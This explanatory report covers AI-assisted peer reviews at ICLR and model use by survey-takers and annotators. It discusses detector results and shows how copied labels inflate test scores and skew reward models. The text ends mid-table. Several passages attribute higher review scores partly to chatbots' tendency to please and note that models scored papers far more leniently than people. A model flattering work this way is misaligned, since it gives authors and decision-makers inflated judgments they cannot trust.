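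The last row of the table matches the pattern in the crowd workers' summaries, where those labelled as machine-written were unusually alike. An area chair learns less from agreement between reviewers if two of them put the same paper into the same chatbot.

### Counting reviews instead of sentences

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being human-written, and 4,887 reviews (17.4%) met that criterion.

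ICLR's older reviews made it possible to correct for false positives. Between 2018 and 2023, when no reviewer could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged between 0.9% and 2.0% of each year's reviews. Subtracting the average of those rates from the 2024 rate left 15.8%. GPTZero's chief technology officer told the team that the company had not trained the detector on these old reviews. Training on them would have made the error rate look lower than it was.

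Russo Latona and colleagues describe 15.8% as a lower bound because they did not correct for assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. If it missed a quarter of them, the true share would be about 22%. The bound also depends on what counts as assistance. The 15.8% figure covers reviews in which a model probably had some part. When the researchers counted only reviews that GPTZero gave less than a 5% probability of being human-written, the share fell to just over 7%.

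The peer-reviewed version of the same study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), added open-source detectors and kept the 15.8% figure.

GPTZero flagged at least one review on 49.4% of submissions. About half would be expected if the flagged reviews, one in six, had been spread across papers at random, because ICLR papers had nearly four reviews each. The figure does mean that model use was not limited to a small part of the conference.

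### Higher scores, mostly for weak papers

Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, since assisted reviews might happen to go to better papers, which would skew a simple comparison of average scores. Across the 3,357 submissions with at least one assisted review and two human ones, scores in the assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19).

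ICLR's scale allows only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A gap of 0.14 would result if one assisted reviewer in seven gave a 6 ("marginally above the acceptance threshold") instead of a 5 ("marginally below"). Because the steps are uneven, the researchers also used a model that uses only the order of the scores. From it they estimated that when an assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

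The gap was wider for weak papers. When another human reviewer had given the paper a 1, the assisted reviews were 0.45 points above the human ones. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found the same pattern using a different approach. They applied Liang and colleagues' mixture method to each review separately and called a review assisted if its estimated α exceeded 15%. Their labels are rough, partly because a review is so short and partly because they took their reference word frequencies from abstracts of computer-science papers, not from reviews. Across ICLR 2024 and 2025, among papers that showed little sign of model use themselves, assisted reviews gave a paper scores about 0.24 points higher than its human reviews did. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for papers that another human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, and close to zero for papers scored 8 or higher.

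Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a model, and may have given middling scores anyway. But the models of the period were also lenient. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. It scored the human-written papers about 1.6 points higher than human reviewers had. Reviewers who used a model gave scores much closer to their colleagues' scores, so most of them evidently did not copy the model's score, although it may have made some of them more lenient.

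The content of assisted reviews differed too. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed ICLR and NeurIPS reviews using a version of the same mixture method and a list of words that models favour. The reviews it picked out were longer than the rest and devoted a larger share of their sentences to summarising the paper and a smaller share to its originality, which is part of what a conference most needs an expert to judge. But Russo Latona and colleagues raise the possibility that shallow reviewing existed all along, and that models have merely made vague reviews longer and more fluent.

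Sharma and colleagues also checked how often a reviewer's score fell on the same side of the acceptance threshold as the final decision. Human reviews did so 77.7% of the time and assisted reviews 73.8%. Among papers that another reviewer had scored 5, just below the threshold, 92% of the assisted reviews that didn't match the decision had recommended accepting a paper that ICLR then rejected. This looks like worse judgment, though it may partly be because area chairs recognised machine prose and gave it less weight.

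### Did it change which papers got in?

A slightly generous review does no harm if the area chair ignores it or the decision is already clear. The third study in *The AI Review Lottery* therefore looked at acceptance decisions for pairs of similar papers.

Russo Latona and colleagues tried to match each of the 2,619 submissions that had exactly one assisted review with a paper that had the same number of reviews, all human. The human scores had to match, but the score in place of the assisted one could take any value, because an assisted review could affect the decision mainly through its score. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an assisted score of 8 could be matched with one that had a 5, a 6 and any third score. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in meaning, according to a language-processing model. They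 found matches for 2,580 submissions.

Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their matches. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged from 5 up to 6, the difference was 4.9 points. The borderline papers with only human reviews had a 73.6% acceptance rate. If the average difference were entirely causal, about 80 of the 2,619 papers would have been accepted because one reviewer used a model. ICLR accepted about 2,260 papers that year.

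The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Matching on scores and text does not control for other factors that influence both which papers get an assisted review and which are accepted. Research field is an obvious candidate, since Liang and colleagues found a fourfold difference between fields in machine text. Text matching controls for field only loosely. About 20% of the matched pairs shared a keyword, though this was far more than the 1% of random pairs that did.

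The researchers calculated how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their result for borderline papers. The difference could lose statistical significance if one paper in a pair had a 52% chance, rather than 50%, of being the one with the assisted review. An imbalance that small is likely.

There are other reasons for caution. The team tested seven score ranges and found a significant result only in the borderline one (p = 0.024), which is weak evidence after seven tests. ICLR's site also keeps only final scores, and some human reviewers may have changed theirs after reading the assisted review, so the scores used for matching may not have been entirely independent of it. Finally, the 2024 preprint's regression tables imply that, among matched papers with only human reviews, ICLR accepted about 21% of those whose shared scores averaged below 2, on a scale where 1 means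 "strong reject". That is hard to believe and suggests an error in the data or in how the team grouped the papers.

A rough calculation gives a smaller effect. Adding 0.14 points to one of a paper's four reviews raises its average by about 0.035. Sharma and colleagues modelled how ICLR's acceptance decisions depended on average scores, and by their figures an increase of that size would raise a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by a little over two percentage points. This is well within the margin of error of the 4.9-point estimate, which runs from about half a point to nine. Around two points seems the better guess, if language models did cause the higher scores. Only random assignment could establish that, and no conference tried it until ICML's experiment in 2026.

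Sharma and colleagues estimate that area chairs also had help from a model in writing 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews, a much larger share than among ordinary reviews. Papers with an assisted meta-review were somewhat more likely to be accepted than papers with similar scores and a human-written one. The model was probably not making these decisions. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a verdict, it accepted 19%, while the area chairs had accepted 47%. Area chairs may instead have let a model write up the easy acceptances and written the rejections themselves, since authors are likely to dispute those.

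### Sentences, reviews and papers

The 10.6% from Liang and colleagues and the 15.8% from Russo Latona and colleagues both describe ICLR 2024. They do not conflict, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of reviews. An average review has 26 sentences, so 10.6% could mean either about three machine-written sentences in every review or about one wholly machine-written review in nine.

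If all the machine-written text was in the 15.8% of reviews that GPTZero's count implies, models wrote roughly two-thirds of the sentences in those reviews (10.6 / 15.8). The fraction would be lower if assisted reviews were longer than others, as Wu and colleagues found, or if GPTZero missed many of them. A fraction of two-thirds is consistent with reviewers having a model expand their notes or draft most of a review, then adding something of their own.

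Sharma and colleagues, using the same definition for both years, found that the share of assisted reviews at ICLR rose from 15.5% in 2024 to 26.7% in 2025. The 10.6% figure can't be compared directly with the later finding that a detector classified a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully machine-written, because the first counts sentences from any review and the second counts only reviews that the detector attributed entirely to a model. Comparing them would suggest that model use doubled in two years, but the real increase was probably much larger.

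## 2024 to 2026: surveys, labels and paid training data

Detectors have several hundred words to analyze in a summary or review, but much of the judgment people sell online consists of only a few words in a survey box, a rating from 1 to 7, or a click on the better of two chatbot answers. To find out how often these answers come from models, researchers have questioned survey-takers, logged their copying and pasting, and read their ChatGPT histories. Their figures range from 1% to 84%, depending on the platform and on whether they count people or pieces of work.

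### What survey-takers admit

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, and 34% said they had used a language model at least once to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The share of answers written with a model's help must be much lower, because most of these people used one only occasionally. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article for Stanford's business school, reports that about a quarter of the participants sometimes used a model and fewer than 10% did so very often.

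The most common reason people gave for using a model was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used one when the instructions were unclear. Those who never used one tended to say that it would make their answers inauthentic or the research invalid, and some considered it cheating. The users' reasons suggest that they were polishing their answers more than handing over the work, but needing help with wording is also a more respectable reason to give a researcher.

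Participants were more likely to report using a model if they were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated. If one group uses chatbots to answer more often than another, a survey comparing the two will partly measure the difference between human and chatbot answers.

The team compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers that language models generated. People wrote more concretely and emotionally, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were more neutral, more positive and more alike, so a survey with many of them would understate how hostile people are to one another. The size of the effect in real surveys is uncertain, because the researchers generated the machine answers themselves, whereas a participant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an angry answer may still submit an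 angry one.

### What their chat histories contain

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that workers used ChatGPT for only 1.0% of Prolific submissions (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%). The 408 workers studied agreed to share their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, which the researchers matched by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

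In 12,564 of those submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing. A language model read the messages and judged that in 7,100 cases ChatGPT had supplied something that could answer the study's questions. The lead author also checked 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

Since even the raw overlap is below 2%, classifier errors can't have hidden much. A bigger concern is that three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those conversations. But they recruited only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should push the estimate up.

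The 1% is also an average over everything the workers did, including studies they abandoned or were screened out of, and many tasks in which a chatbot would have been no use. It is compatible with the finding by Veselovsky and colleagues that models wrote about a third of the summaries in a task that suited them. The 1% offers some reassurance to a researcher running an attitude survey on Prolific, but not to one who asks workers to write 200 words on a dull subject.

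At this rate the damage to a typical study is small. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which machine help on 10% of responses shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and they observed machine help at a tenth of that rate. They also found no upward trend over the three years, although the models improved greatly.

Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for help at least once, but they averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, so a single lapse is weak evidence of how a person usually works. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.4%.

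In July 2026 the same team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had at some time used an AI tool to help complete a study. The researchers also ran a list experiment, in which people see several statements and report only how many are true. Comparing the average counts with and without the statement about AI gives an estimate of how many workers had used it, without revealing any individual's answer. That estimate was 14.2%, not clearly different from the direct answer.

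Both figures look too low. About 63% of Prolific workers in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the 408 whose histories the team read, at least 43% of the whole sample had used it on a study. Those 408 may have been unusual, since they were experienced workers who had agreed to share their histories. People may also forget, or not count, the one task in several hundred where they asked a chatbot something. A list experiment makes it safer to admit chatbot use but doesn't correct for forgetting. The two surveys drew different samples and asked different questions, so the drop from 34% to 11% doesn't show that use declined.

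### Prolific and Mechanical Turk

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using a model if they copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted using one. They suspected 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk.

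The samples are small, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. However, the 84% may count some people more than once. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together or were the same person. None of the Prolific participants had such addresses.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
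| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific users who say they have used a model for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific users who say they have used AI on any study | 11% (direct), 14% (list) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users whose histories contain help with a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Those users' submissions that had help from ChatGPT | 1% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants flagged in one survey, Prolific | 8% |
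| Xu and Malkin | Participants flagged in one survey, Mechanical Turk | 84% |

Other survey researchers have looked for machine text in the answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied two detection methods to seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of machine-written answers in those run after 2022. But most detectors need long passages. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that examining all of a person's answers together is more promising, since habits that don't show in one short reply can show across a questionnaire.

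### How well the checks work

Models easily pass the usual attention tests, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. But Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected model users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

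Suspected users also answered open-ended attention questions differently from the other participants. When asked "What's the shape of a red ball?", 80% of suspected users described a sphere, while 69% of the others wrote something like "round" or "a circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

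These comparisons may partly reflect differences between two workforces rather than between model users and everyone else, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 workers came from Prolific. The questions may still be useful, but a worker can avoid detection by answering the silly ones without a model.

Tab-switching was a poor test for AI use. Classifying participants by frequent switching was right 80% of the time, but calling everyone human would have been right 77% of the time. A filter for suspiciously fast work would not have helped either, because the suspected users' median time was about ten minutes, against six for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Asking participants not to use AI may have helped on Prolific. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people who received this request, but they had flagged only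 four without it.

Prolific tested its own detector and found few false flags, but the tests don't show how many cases it misses. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the detector examines only open-ended questions. In their data, 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers, which the detector does not check.

Workers also had little to lose. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Among submissions where the worker's own chat contained the study's ban on AI, requesters made 60 payment decisions and paid the worker every time. Some requesters may have noticed and quietly left the answer out of their analysis, as Prolific advises, but that would have given the worker no reason to stop.

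Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies, which makes sense when a few people produce most of the assisted answers. A single assisted answer is hard to identify, but hundreds from the same worker form a pattern. Tracking could also do more harm to a wrongly suspected worker, because the suspicion would follow them from one requester to the next.

### Labels that leave no prose

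There is no good estimate of how often annotators use a model to choose their multiple-choice labels or preference ratings, which contain no text for a detector to analyze.

The chat histories come closest to measuring how often workers hand their judgments to a model. Workers got help with choices, ratings or exact answers in about 3,700 submissions, or 0.5% of the total. These submissions were for research studies, so the figure may not apply to annotation for AI companies. In the same data, workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert annotation is often long and well paid.

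Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find copied labels without knowing the right answers. The requester first has a popular model label the items. Then, among items that the model labeled the same, the requester checks whether a worker's label for an item matches other workers' labels for that item more often than it matches their labels for different items. It will if the worker reads the items, because other readers are reacting to the same content. A worker who copies the model gives every item in the group the same label, so the two rates of agreement don't differ.

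Suppose a model has labeled every comment in a batch toxic, and honest workers label 70% of them toxic. Suppose also that two honest workers give the same comment the same label 80% of the time. Their labels for two different comments would match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An honest worker's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.22. A worker who copies the model labels every comment toxic and matches an honest worker 70% of the time on both the same comment and different comments, so the copier's score is zero.

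The researchers tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters, and it performed better on mixed crowds than the alternatives they tried. It requires several labels per item and works best when the requester has correctly guessed which model the cheaters use. If two workers copy a different model, they can agree with each other for reasons the requester's model doesn't account for. The method can also fail against a worker who reads the items and mixes their own view with a model's. It has not yet produced an estimate of how common copying is in real annotation.

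### Contractors who train commercial chatbots

The public evidence about the annotators who matter most to AI developers comes from journalism. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. Their work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. One said colleagues used AI, and lost their jobs for it, "all the time". Another admitted using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work.

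These accounts show that the practice exists and that contractors have been fired for it, but not how common it is. They come from only three anonymous people, and "tons" of offenders among thousands could mean 2% or 40%.

Mercor, a company that supplied two of Cox's sources, says its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. An internal document from one project tells the people who check contractors' work not to use detectors such as GPTZero, because they are unreliable. It tells them to judge the overall pattern instead, and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Checkers also look for repeated words, frequent dashes and very quick work. No one has published a figure for how often they are right, and fired contractors are presumably told little about the evidence.

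A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Checks for AI use would not catch this contractor, whose labels would be less accurate than a chatbot's. Banning models therefore protects the data only if the annotators who comply actually evaluate the responses.

### How copied labels distort a test

Copied labels make a model look better than it is when developers use them to test the same model. Suppose that model A answers yes/no questions and is right on 80% of them. Workers who label the test items are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model and a worker agree when both are right or both are wrong:

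0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

So the model scores 74%, a little below its true accuracy, because some of the workers' labels are wrong. Now let workers copy 30% of the labels from model A. It agrees with every copied label, so its score becomes

0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.818

or about 82%. The model has not improved. A developer can discover a model error only where the model is wrong and the label is right, and the share of items where this happens falls from 18% (0.2 × 0.9) to 12.6% (0.7 × 0.18). Nearly a third of the visible errors have disappeared.

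The distortion is worse when a developer compares models. Model B is better than A. It gets 85% of its answers right, and its mistakes are unrelated to those made by A or the workers.

| | True accuracy | Score on clean labels | Score when 30% are copied from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| Model B | 85% | 78.0% | 75.9% |

B loses points when it correctly labels an item for which a worker copied A's mistake. In this example, the ranking reverses once workers copy just over 12% of the labels. At 1%, the rate in the Prolific histories, A gains only about a quarter of a point. Whether this matters in practice depends on the copying rate, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

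Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. If a developer takes the majority of three labels per item, and workers independently copy 30% of those labels, A's score rises from 78% to 85%. The share of items with a visible model error falls from 19.4% to 13.8%, a 29% drop, which is almost the same as with single labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, observed an inflated score with real annotators. They asked Prolific workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a label counted if three of them chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions and others did not. The researchers supplied the suggestions openly, so the experiment measures what annotators do with a model's answer, not how often they seek one out.

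The crowd's labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's when workers saw no suggestions and with 81–87% when they did, depending on how the page displayed the suggestions. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the crowd's labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen suggestions in plain text. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

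GPT-4's suggestions also changed the findings about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. With the suggestions they found 19, which would have made the rarest personal motive for vaccination appear to be one of the most common.

Some of the increase may have been real improvement. With 20 labels to choose from, workers probably overlook some that fit, and a suggestion could remind them. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key to distinguish useful reminders from errors that workers accepted. A developer whose model scores well on such labels can't distinguish them either, and doesn't know about the problem when workers copy covertly.

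When annotators copy one model's labels, another model can look more accurate. Llama, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's. The two models agreed with each other more than either did with people, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by testing a model that the annotators didn't use.

### When a model learns from its own answers

In training, copied labels remove corrections that the developer has paid for. Among 1,000 items like those in the example above, model A gets 200 wrong. Workers who judge these 200 themselves disagree with the model on 180 and mistakenly agree with it on 20. If workers copy 30% of the labels from A, only 126 labels disagree with it and 74 confirm its errors, and the developer believes that a person endorsed all 74.

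Preference ratings allow a subtler version of this. A developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then tunes the chatbot to earn high rewards. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, if people prefer answer X to answer Y with probability p, the reward model learns to score X higher by

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose people prefer longer, more polished answers 60% of the time, and a chatbot asked to judge picks them 90% of the time. With honest ratings, the longer answers get an extra reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. If annotators hand 30% of the ratings to the chatbot, the longer answers win 69% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9), and the extra reward nearly doubles to ln(0.69 / 0.31), or 0.80. Tuning then pushes the model further towards the chatbot's preference. If annotators consult the tuned model about the next batch,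 the effect can grow.

A more drastic worry is that models trained on model-made data will deteriorate. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* mentions this risk, citing Shumailov and colleagues, and Cox raises it under its usual name, "model collapse". It is a weaker argument here than the loss of corrections, because most of the human information remains if workers copy only a minority of the labels from a model, and nobody has shown that covert copying has degraded a commercial model.

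Training on model output can be useful, and developers do it deliberately with a model they have chosen and answers they have filtered. An annotator who secretly consults a stronger model than the one in training may also submit better answers than their own. But a developer who thinks the labels are human pays an expert's fee for answers they could have generated themselves, and can't filter the labels by source, give the model-written ones less weight or keep them out of the test set.

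## November 2025: a fifth of ICLR reviews classified as fully machine-written

ICLR published the reviews for its 2026 conference around 11 November 2025, and dozens of researchers soon complained online about reviews and papers that seemed to come from chatbots. A blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collected some examples. One reviewer objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer without removing its opening remarks.

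Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also suspected that reviews he had received were machine-written. Miryam Naddaf reported this in *Nature*, and *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Pam, 2025) reposted the opening of the article. The reviews were wordy and full of bullet points, and they asked for statistical analyses that reviewers in the field don't usually request. Neubig had no proof, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews for machine text. Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram Labs, replied the next day.

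Pangram announced its results on 18 November. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's software classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully machine-written. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement.

### Five categories and a control

Pangram used a new detector called EditLens, which estimates how heavily a model has edited a text. It sorts texts into five categories: fully human-written, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited, and fully AI-generated. The three middle categories also cover text that a person wrote with a model's help.

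As a control, the company ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT existed. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) counts over 10,000 of them. EditLens marked 12 as edited to some degree and none as fully generated. Zero errors in 10,000 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean at most 23 false alarms among 75,800 reviews. False alarms on unaided human writing therefore can't explain the 15,899 reviews marked as fully generated, unless reviewers' style has changed a great deal since 2022 or EditLens had trained on the control reviews.

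More importantly, the control reviews from 2022 can't show how often EditLens mistakes a polished human review for a generated one, because nobody could have polished a review with ChatGPT then.

### How far to trust the 21%

Pangram sells detection, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt it, so a high figure was good publicity. But the company also published its label for every review online, which let other researchers check the work.

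Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 papers and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular reviewer of submitting a machine-written review. Pangram had labelled two of those reviews fully human and 50 fully AI-generated. In those 50 cases, authors often had evidence such as invented citations, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. In the other eight, the authors had only vague suspicions.

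This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram's labels were public while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers, so some authors may have looked up a review before complaining about it. People also complain about the most blatant cases, which are the easiest for a detector to identify.

Baumann and colleagues cite an independent evaluation by Jabarian and Imas that found almost no false positives among ICLR's 2022 reviews. A 2026 NeurIPS post about machine-written submissions also cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. These low rates do not resolve the problem of polished reviews.

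Saha and colleagues addressed that problem in detector tests published four months after Pangram's announcement. Pangram's 3.1% error rate on polished reviews applied only when the model had strict instructions to add nothing. When the instructions were looser, Pangram labelled around 20% of the polished reviews "AI", although some of those contained new points from the model. Pangram also produced false positives on reviews translated by a model, but not on reviews with light corrections of the kind Grammarly makes.

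Other detectors have the same difficulty as Pangram. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested newer ones on the same collection of reviews. They made no mistakes on unaided human reviews and caught nearly all the machine-written ones, but they labelled polished human reviews "AI" too often.

Saha and colleagues are right to conclude that the 21% probably overstates how many reviews were fully machine-written, but polishing is unlikely to be the main reason. If 56% of ICLR's reviews involved a model and all of those reviewers used it only for polishing, Pangram would have labelled fewer than 2% of all reviews "AI" at the 3.1% error rate, and only about 11% even at the 20% rate.

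Most of the 21% must therefore be reviews in which a model did more than polish the text. Many may have started as a reviewer's own notes, since Pangram gave the "AI" label to over 90% of the reviews that Saha and colleagues had expanded from a person's key points. The safest reading is that models wrote most of the words in roughly a fifth of the reviews. The figure does not measure how many reviewers contributed nothing of their own.

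### Small error rates in a large conference

An error rate that hardly affects the overall estimate can still do a lot of harm to individuals. If people had written all 75,800 reviews, a detector would wrongly flag this many:

| False positive rate | Reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Pangram's own figure for unaided human text) | 8 |
| 0.1% | 76 |
| 1% | 758 |

A 1% error rate would change the 21% estimate by only about one point, but it would put hundreds of reviewers under false suspicion of misconduct. Pangram publicly labeled individual reviews, and a security breach a few days later exposed many reviewers' names, so a wrong label could be linked to a named person.

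### Did reviewers delegate their judgment?

According to Baumann and colleagues, reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for all others. They also gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today estimated the averages from Pangram's chart at about 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for fully human-written ones.

Emi infers from the higher scores in machine-written reviews that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment. If reviewers had used a model only to express their own opinions, Emi argues, human and machine-written reviews would have had the same average score. On this reading, the higher scores reflect chatbots' tendency to please.

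The argument works only if similar reviewers wrote both sets of reviews, about similar papers. Pangram compared plain averages, which don't account for differences between the papers. Some fields use models more than others, and papers with more machine text got lower scores, so the mix of papers could have widened or narrowed the gap. The studies of earlier ICLR conferences found a gap even between reviews of the same paper, which suggests that the papers don't explain all of it.

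Differences between reviewers are harder to rule out as a cause of the milder scores. ICLR 2026 gave reviewers an average of five papers to review in two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises the *Nature* report. Bharath Hariharan, the senior programme chair, called this load much higher than in the past. Overloaded or inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to use a chatbot. They may also be less willing to condemn a paper they haven't read closely, in which case they would have given milder scores even without one.

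The gap of 0.3 points suggests that most of the reviewers whose text Pangram labelled fully machine-written did not adopt a chatbot's default score. ICLR's 2026 scores went up in steps of two, from 0 to 10, so a gap of 0.3 would arise if about one machine-written review in seven was a single step more generous. When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 of the conference's papers on their own, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. If each reviewer either copied a score like these or chose their own, a gap of 0.3 would mean that between one in ten and one in six copied. This estimate is rough, because a reviewer can ask for a harsh review as easily as a kind one.

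The scores don't rule out that these reviewers delegated their judgment. A reviewer can decide on a 4 after skimming the abstract and have a model supply the reasons. The average score would then look human, even though the criticisms, which authors and area chairs use, came from the model.

A better test compares the criticisms themselves. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match those that were the same. In the 2026 and 2027 rounds of ICLR, two reviews of the same paper shared more of their criticisms when a detector called MELD had flagged both than when it had flagged neither. The difference was 4.5 percentage points, on a base of 10.8% for unflagged pairs in 2026. When Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their criticisms, the measured overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so similar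 wording explains little of the difference. Reviewers who used models probably took some criticisms from them, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector on the same principle. It generates several machine reviews of a paper and measures how closely each claim in the real review matches the claims in them. Models tend to converge on the same criticisms, while people raise more unusual ones. The detector combines this comparison with ordinary measures of wording. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, its results were very different from Pangram's:

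| Detector | Fully machine-written | Human, refined with a model | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Pangram) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Sem-Detect's 5% estimate is probably too low. In tests it recognised 91% of generated reviews from the models it had trained on, but only about two-thirds of those from unfamiliar models. Correcting for the lower rate would raise the estimate to about 8%. Sem-Detect also labelled 35% of unaided human reviews as refined, so its estimate for that category is probably too high.

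Part of the remaining gap may come from reviews that models expanded from human notes. EditLens tends to classify such a review by its machine wording, while Sem-Detect may pick up the human ideas in it. If so, both results could be correct, because models may have written most of the words in a fifth of the reviews, while a smaller share, perhaps closer to a tenth, had no substantial human opinion behind them. This is a guess, since there are no reviews of known origin from 2026 to check it against.

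### Did it matter for decisions?

ICLR scores cluster near the acceptance threshold, so small changes can reverse decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models a conference that accepts the papers with the highest average scores. In that model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one step would reverse the decision on about 30% of ICLR 2026 submissions.

Scores in the reviews that Pangram labelled fully machine-written also predicted ICLR's decisions less well than scores in other reviews. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The average score from the reviews labelled fully machine-written ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time, compared with about 82% for the average from the other reviews.

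Part of this difference comes from the number of reviews rather than their quality. Most papers had fewer fully machine-written reviews than other reviews, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were much closer, at 80% and 75%. Area chairs had also received ICLR's alerts about suspected machine-written reviews. If they gave those reviews less weight, equally sound scores would predict decisions less well.

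### Why 10.6%, 15.8% and 21% are not a trend

The first two of the three best-known estimates for ICLR describe the same reviews, from the 2024 conference. The second estimate is five points higher, but that difference can't reflect growth over time, so the three estimates together don't show a steady rise.

| Conference | Estimate | What it counts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 10.6% | Sentences attributed to a model | Word frequencies across all reviews |
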